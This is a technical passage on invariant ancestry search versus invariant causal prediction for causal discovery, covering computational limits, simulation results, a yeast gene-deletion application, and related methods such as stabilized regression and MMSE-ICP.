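With a hundred predictors, there are 101 sets to consider for m = 1 and 5,051 for m = 2, compared with about 10^30 subsets in total. Capping the size of each set does not cap the size of the output. With m = 1, IAS still returns every predictor in a chain.

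By Proposition 5.4, the capped oracle output always contains only ancestors of Y, and it equals S_IAS if m is at least the size of the largest minimally invariant set. If m is at least the size of the smallest one and E does not act on Y directly, the proposition also guarantees that the output is still invariant and contains S_ICP. On graph A with m = 1, IAS finds {3} but not {1,2}, so it returns only X3. On graph B, both minimally invariant sets have two members, so IAS with m = 1 returns nothing, although ICP returns X1.

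Theorem 5.5 gives the capped search the same asymptotic guarantee as Theorem 5.2, with C(m) as the correction factor. The test needs level and power only for sets with at most m members. Wrongly rejecting a minimally invariant set of size m does no harm, because the capped search never reaches the larger sets that contain it. A user can therefore test sets of size m at a higher level, which makes false acceptances less likely.

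### Comparison with ICP on many predictors

For large systems, ICP can shorten its search by considering only the Markov boundary of Y, which consists of Y's parents, its children and the other parents of those children. Given the values of these variables, the remaining predictors carry no further information about Y. The boundary includes all parents of Y, so ICP's guarantee still holds if the boundary is known. In practice it has to be estimated, for example with lasso regression.

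Restricting the search to the Markov boundary can even help ICP. In graph A the boundary is {3,4}, which rules out the competing set {1,2}, and ICP then returns X3. The same restriction would make IAS miss most ancestors, because they lie outside the boundary. In a chain, only the last predictor would remain.

Mogensen and colleagues compared capped IAS with ICP on the Markov boundary, using an oracle and sparse random graphs. The environment acted on up to 10% of the predictors. With 1,000 predictors and m = 1, or 100 predictors and m = 2, IAS returned more variables on average than ICP. With 100 predictors and m = 1, its advantage disappeared when the environment acted on about 10% of the predictors, and ICP returned more when that share exceeded roughly 15%.

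The Markov boundary contained only about 3.5 variables on average, so ICP had few sets to test but also few variables to find. Comparing the methods by the number of variables returned favours IAS, because all ancestors count, and does not show that IAS found more parents.

### When the graph is known

If the graph is known, both sets can be computed without any tests. The closed formula gives S_ICP quickly, but Mogensen and colleagues know of no formula as simple for S_IAS. They use an existing algorithm that lists all minimal separators, and the time between one set and the next grows at most with the cube of d. On 500 dense random graphs with 15 predictors, five of them under intervention, a standard implementation had a median speed-up of about 17 over a brute-force search among the ancestors of Y, and a maximum of more than 1,900. The full list can still be exponentially long, as the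 example of parallel chains shows.

Computing S_IAS may not require listing every set, since it is their union. It would be enough to check, for each predictor, whether some minimal separator contains it. Mogensen and colleagues leave open whether this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor proved in *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) that checking whether some minimal separator contains a given set of variables is NP-complete in directed acyclic graphs, but their proof applies only when that set grows with the problem, so it does not cover a single predictor.

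Kenig (2023), in *Listing Small Minimal s, t-separators in FPT-Delay*, proved, for undirected graphs only, that it is hard to decide whether some minimal separator of two non-adjacent vertices contains a given vertex v. The proof shows that such a separator exists exactly when a chordless path between the two vertices passes through v. A path is chordless if no edge joins two of its vertices that are not neighbours on the path.

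When E is not a parent of Y, a predictor belongs to S_IAS if and only if it lies on a chordless path from E to Y in the moralised graph. IAS therefore misses X2 when E acts on X1, and X1 acts on Y both directly and through X2. The only path from E to Y through X2 is E – X1 – X2 – Y, and the edge between X1 and Y is a chord of that path.

Kenig's hardness result does not carry over in the same way, because moralised graphs are a special class. For instance, all neighbours of Y in such a graph are joined to one another, which could make the problem easier. The directed case with a single variable still seems to be open.

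### Can a better search avoid the exponential cost?

When the graph is unknown, there is stronger evidence that the heavy computation is unavoidable in the worst case. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression in two environments. It shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has regression coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero. This holds even if the covariances are known exactly, so that no statistical testing is involved. The problem remains NP-hard when the environments differ enough to identify the causal solution.

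The theorem defines invariance only in terms of the coefficients, so it does not apply directly to IAS, which requires that the whole distribution of Y given the predictors stay the same. It still suggests that a fast general method is unlikely. With set size capped at a fixed m, the number of tests is polynomial in d, but this doesn't conflict with the theorem because a capped search may miss every invariant set.

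Methods that look only for parents can sometimes run fewer tests by following a single path through the subsets. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) proposes starting from a large invariant set that includes all parents and removing one variable at a time. At each step, the method keeps the invariant subset that predicts Y best. This suits a search for one set, but IAS requires every minimally invariant set, and these may lie on many paths.

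Zhang and colleagues replace testing each set with optimisation. They score each set by how much its regression coefficients and prediction error differ between environments. For each predictor, a mixed-integer program finds the lowest score among the sets that exclude that predictor. If even this score is too high to be due to chance, every invariant set must contain the predictor, so it is a parent of Y. With d predictors, this requires solving d optimisation problems instead of running 2^d tests, and the solver can discard whole groups of sets without examining each one. The solver can also certify how far its solution is from the best possible.

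The search still takes a lot of computation in the worst case. In simulations of a related estimation task, the exact solver's running time rose rapidly with the number of predictors. A heuristic that adds or removes one predictor at a time was much faster and about equally accurate, but it does not provide a certificate by itself.

The method targets the same intersection as ICP, so it does not look for ancestors. However, Zhang and colleagues describe how to list the most invariant sets in turn by excluding each set already found. A version for IAS would instead have to find the smallest set with an acceptable score, then exclude all supersets of the sets found so far. It would still depend on the score's power to detect non-invariant sets.

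## What the experiments found and what the selected variables are good for

The guarantee in Theorem 5.2 holds only in the limit of large samples. Mogensen and colleagues ran simulations to see how IAS performs with ordinary amounts of data, then applied it to gene-deletion data from yeast.

### Simulated linear models

The simulations used 100 random linear Gaussian models with six predictors and another 100 with a hundred predictors. Each model had an undisturbed environment and a second in which some predictors were fixed at 1, about one standard deviation from their usual mean. One predictor was fixed in the small models, and one to ten in the large ones. The simulations included 50 datasets per model at each of four sample sizes. They used α = 0.05 and α0 = 10^−6, and the search in the large models covered only single predictors.

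The table gives averages for the small models. The last column follows from the two IAS columns before it.

| Observations | ICP empty | IAS empty | IAS contains only ancestors | Non-empty IAS outputs with a non-ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.3% | 89.6% | 96.6% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 30.4% | 10.0% | 75.7% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 24.9% | 1.0% | 83.7% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 22.9% | 0.2% | 93.8% | 6% |

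With 100 observations, IAS usually returns no variables, because it tests the empty set at a much stricter level than ICP does. From 1,000 observations on, IAS returns an empty set less often than ICP. ICP's share of empty results levels off at around 23%, probably because its oracle output is empty in some of the models.

An empty output counts as containing only ancestors, which explains why the figure in the first row is as high as 96.6%. At 1,000 observations, the test can usually reject the empty set but often cannot reject other non-invariant sets, and the figure drops to 75.7%. At 100,000 observations, it is still slightly below the nominal 95%.

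The median model did better than these averages. At every sample size, IAS returned only ancestors in all 50 datasets for at least half of the small models, so the errors came from the rest. In a few models, IAS never returned only ancestors, even with 100,000 observations. This is compatible with Theorem 5.2, which guarantees that the error probability eventually falls to α in each model that meets its assumptions but doesn't specify how much data this takes. The required sample size can differ greatly between models, and a user with a single dataset cannot directly tell whether it is large enough. For ICP, the median probability of returning only ancestors was at least 95% at every sample size.

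Mogensen and colleagues also repeated the small simulations with interventions half as strong. With 1,000 observations, the IAS output was empty in 40.2% of runs and contained no non-ancestors in 81.1%. They conclude that weaker interventions make IAS less informative but not less accurate. However, the share of non-empty outputs with a non-ancestor rose from 27% to about 32%, so a non-empty result is somewhat less trustworthy when interventions are weaker.

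As expected, IAS rarely returned an empty set at α0 = 0.05 but made more mistakes, although the median probability of returning only ancestors never fell below 80%. At α0 = 10^−12, that median was 100% at all sample sizes tested, but IAS always returned an empty set with 100 observations. With a hundred predictors and 1,000 observations, it still returned an empty set about half the time.

Mogensen and colleagues scored each method by dividing the number of variables in both its output and the true ancestor set by the number in either. The oracle outputs of IAS and ICP differed in 42 of the 100 small models, and IAS scored higher on average in these. The methods scored about equally well in the other 58. This measure favours IAS, since ICP looks only for parents. Nguyen and Sabuncu ran similar simulations in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error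 Testing* but counted parents instead. IAS still recovered a larger share of the parents than ICP, so its additional variables are not all distant ancestors.

All of the IAS paper's simulations used linear models, which suit the residual test. An example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues shows what can happen otherwise. The environment shifts X1, and

Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + N1,
X2 = 0.5·X1² − X1 + Y + N2,

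where N1 and N2 are independent Gaussian noise terms with equal variance. The set {1} is invariant, but a linear regression on X1 leaves out the squared term, so the test eventually rejects it. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X2 = X1² + N1 + N2, and therefore Y = X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.5·(N1 − N2). This is an exact linear model whose error is independent of both predictors, so the test accepts {1,2}. It is the only set that passes in large samples, and both ICP and IAS would return X2, which is an effect of Y.

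### Estimating the whole graph first

If we knew the graph, we could read the minimally invariant sets from it. Mogensen and colleagues therefore compared IAS with a method that first estimates the graph and the intervention targets, using the existing algorithm UT-IGSP, and then lists the minimal separators in the estimated graph.

With six predictors, the two-step method did better than IAS up to 1,000 observations and slightly worse after that. With a hundred predictors it did badly:

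| | IAS, 1,000 obs. | Graph first, 1,000 obs. | IAS, 100,000 obs. | Graph first, 100,000 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ancestors | 84.6% | 15.3% | 94.7% | 14.7% |
| Empty | 52.0% | 12.3% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Similarity to ancestor set (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The two-step method returned a non-empty set of ancestors in only about 3% of runs, and more data did not help. Mogensen and colleagues suggest that the method solves a harder problem than necessary, because most of the graph does not affect which variables separate E from Y. They tried only one graph-estimation algorithm, so another might do better.

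### Yeast genes

The yeast data contain the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 samples that each lack one known gene. Because there are so many genes, Mogensen and colleagues tested predictors only one at a time (m = 1). They took each gene in turn as the response and tested at α0 = 10^−12 whether its activity differed between the two environments. They found no difference for 3,631 genes, which left 2,539 responses.

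For each remaining response Y and candidate ancestor X, they set aside any sample in which either gene was missing. They then tested the empty set again and accepted {X} as invariant if its p-value was above 0.25. This threshold is stricter than the usual 0.05 because a finding here comes from accepting invariance.

The sample without gene X then served to check each pair. A pair counted as correct if the activity of Y in that sample was below the 1st or above the 99th percentile of its activity in ordinary cells. IAS found 23 pairs, of which 7 were correct and 16 incorrect. ICP, which Peters and colleagues had applied to the same data, found 8 pairs, of which 6 were correct and 2 incorrect.

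Seven out of 23 is still far better than chance, since a deletion with no effect on Y would pass the check only about 2% of the time. The check is noisy because it uses a single sample per pair, and variation in intermediate genes can hide a distant ancestor's effect. But when Mogensen and colleagues widened the percentile range that counts as an effect, the success rate of random guessing rose about as much as IAS's did. There is therefore little reason to think that many of the 16 failures were real effects that narrowly missed the cutoff.

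Low power probably explains some of the failures. For {X} to be invariant, X has to block the influence of every other deletion on Y. With more than a thousand deletions, this should rarely be exactly true, so the test probably missed violations in some of the accepted pairs.

With a stricter α0 of 10^−15 or below, more than 80% of the pairs were correct, but at most five pairs remained, so IAS found fewer correct pairs than ICP. The suitable threshold also seems to depend on the data. Mogensen and colleagues used 10^−6 in the main simulations and 10^−12 here, and they give no general rule for choosing α0.

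Nguyen and Sabuncu later reported 20 correct pairs out of 30 on the same data with fastICP, their method that starts from a large invariant set and removes one variable at a time. This result is not directly comparable with the 7 out of 23 from the IAS experiment. They used the same percentile criterion but validated differently, splitting the deletion samples into three parts and using two thirds of them in each run, always without the sample that lacked X. They also ranked the predictions by confidence and scored the top of the list, whereas the IAS experiment counted every pair that passed fixed thresholds. When Nguyen and Sabuncu ran ICP and IAS under their own scheme, fastICP did best overall, but the methods performed very similarly when limited to fewer than eight predictions.

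### Using the output for prediction

A list of ancestors suggests which variables to intervene on, although intervening on a distant ancestor may have less effect than intervening on a parent. Mogensen and colleagues also propose using the selected variables to predict Y. Since S_IAS is invariant whenever E does not act on Y directly, a model based on these variables should predict equally well in all the observed environments.

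This stability may not extend to new environments. Suppose that

E → X1 → Y ← X2, with Y = X1 + X2 + noise,

where X2 and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. The environment influences Y only through X1, so {1} is the only minimally invariant set and IAS selects only X1. The best prediction from X1 is X1 itself, with a mean squared error of 2 in every observed environment. If a new environment shifts X2 by 3, Y also shifts by 3 but the prediction does not. The average error is then 3 and the mean squared error rises to 11.

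The set {1,2} is also invariant. A model that uses both variables has a mean squared error of 1 in the observed environments and in the new one. IAS leaves out X2 because it is not needed to explain the differences between the observed environments. The parent set, by contrast, remains invariant under any intervention that does not act on Y directly.

IAS can also select variables that don't help predict Y. In the chain E → X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, it returns all three predictors, but X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known. With unlimited data, including them does no harm. But in a chain of 100 normally distributed predictors with 200 observations, a linear regression on all of them has about twice the expected squared error of a regression on the last one alone, because it has to estimate 99 unnecessary coefficients.

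Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) designed "stabilized regression" specifically for prediction in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*. The method fits a model to each subset of the predictors, scores each model on stability across environments and on predictive accuracy, and averages the models that score well on both. In the example above, {1} and {1,2} are equally stable but {1,2} predicts better, so the method would favour the set that includes X2.

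Stabilized regression, unlike IAS, may also use effects of Y. Pfister and colleagues define the "stable blanket" of Y, which consists of its parents, those of its children that the interventions do not make unstable, and the other parents of those children. A child is unstable if an intervention acts directly on it or on another child of Y from which it descends. They prove that no other set stable under the interventions considered predicts Y better.

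In graph A, the stable blanket is {3,4}. If Y = X3 + noise and X4 = Y + noise, and both noise terms have variance 1, adding X4 as a predictor halves the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5. But if a new environment shifts X4 by 3, the predictions shift by 1.5 although Y has not changed. A model based on the IAS output {1,2,3} would be unaffected.

Pfister and colleagues also state that stability in the observed environments carries over to new ones only if any intervention that could change the relationship between Y and the selected variables has already produced a visible change in the observed environments. For the set {1} in the example, some observed environment would have had to disturb X2, and IAS would then have selected X2 as well.

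Heinze-Deml and colleagues compute a prediction interval from each accepted set and report the union of these intervals instead of choosing a single set. The parent set is among the accepted sets with probability at least 1 − α, so the union is likely to include a prediction that remains valid when other variables change. In the example, the union would include the prediction based on {1,2}.

They tested this on the fertility data by leaving out one continent at a time and predicting how fertility in its countries changed from 1973 to 2008. Nominal 80% intervals contained the true change in 88% of cases, compared with 61% for a random forest that used all the predictors. However, the union can be much wider than an interval from a single model.

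### Other responses to an empty ICP result

IAS is one of several ways to learn something when ICP returns nothing. The table shows the result each would give for graph A if the tests made no errors.

| Method | Conclusion | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| ICP | none | nothing |
| IAS | X1, X2 and X3 are ancestors | the distinction between parents and other ancestors, and the finite-sample guarantee |
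| Defining sets | {1,3} and {2,3} each contain a parent | the identity of the parent |
| Invariant set with the least error | X3 is the parent | the error guarantee |

Defining sets are the smallest sets that share a member with every accepted set. They have the same guarantee as ICP and do not need a test with power. They can also be much more specific than the union of the accepted sets. In the fertility example, the three accepted sets together contain seven of the nine predictors, so taking their union without the stricter test levels that IAS uses would label all seven as ancestors. Infant and under-five mortality form a defining set of only two predictors.

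A defining set can also be enough to predict the effect of an intervention on all its members. When Heinze-Deml and colleagues varied only one of the two mortality rates, not all the accepted models predicted a change in fertility, but all of them predicted higher fertility at higher mortality when both rates varied together. A policy that improves child health would probably change both rates, so predicting its effect on fertility may not require knowing which one is the parent.

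The last method in the table is MMSE-ICP (MMSE stands for minimum mean squared error), which Nguyen and Sabuncu introduced alongside fastICP. Like IAS, it finds the minimally invariant sets, but it returns only the one that predicts Y with the smallest error. This works because no set of non-descendants of Y can predict Y better than Y's parents, and only sets that contain all the parents can do equally well. In graph A, the parent set {3} predicts better than {1,2}, because X1 and X2 carry no information about the noise in X3. In graph B, the method would choose the parent set {1,3} over {1,2}.

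Nguyen and Sabuncu state that MMSE-ICP finds all the parents if every parent is a descendant of E and the tests make no errors. These conditions are not sufficient. Suppose again that E acts on X1, and X1 acts on Y both directly and through X2. Both parents are descendants of E, but {1} is already invariant, so the algorithm skips {1,2} and returns only X1. The proof assumes that no proper subset of the parents is invariant, which is false here. The result holds if this assumption is added as a condition. MMSE-ICP also misses X2 in the prediction example, where X2 is not a descendant of E.

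MMSE-ICP lacks an error guarantee like ICP's because it relies on accurate tests and on ranking the prediction errors correctly. It also takes as long as ICP. With 21 predictors and 1,000 observations, the greedy search in fastICP took 0.39 seconds on average, compared with about half an hour for ICP. But it tests only some of the subsets, so one wrong decision can lead it to the wrong set.

Li and Goeman instead change what the guarantee covers. Their "true discovery bound" gives a minimum number of parents for any set R of predictors:

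t(R) = the smallest number of members that R shares with any accepted set.

The parent set is accepted with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is accepted, R contains at least t(R) parents. This holds for all sets R at once, so users may look at the data before choosing R. The defining sets are the smallest sets with a bound of 1. In graph A, {3} is an accepted set with only one member, so no bound can exceed 1 and the bounds give no information beyond the defining sets.

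The bounds are more useful when ICP fails because of low power. In simulations with ten predictors, eight of them parents, and 50 observations in each of 11 environments, ICP found 1.37 variables on average at α = 0.05, while the lower bound on the number of parents among all ten predictors averaged 3.24. On data about 4,739 American students, ICP identified two causes of completing a bachelor's degree at α = 0.1: the student's test score and whether the father was a college graduate. The bounds also showed that at least five of a set of eight variables were causes. Li and Goeman recommend replacing the original ICP output with the bounds, because the bounds retain everything ICP finds and need no further assumptions.

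Li and Goeman also offer a looser guarantee, false discovery rate control, which limits the expected share of non-parents in the output to α. With this guarantee, their method often found more parents than ICP in simulations, but sometimes fewer, especially when the interventions were weak and α was small. In the student data it added one variable, an indicator that the student was neither Black nor Hispanic, which they consider more likely to be a proxy for socio-economic circumstances than a cause.
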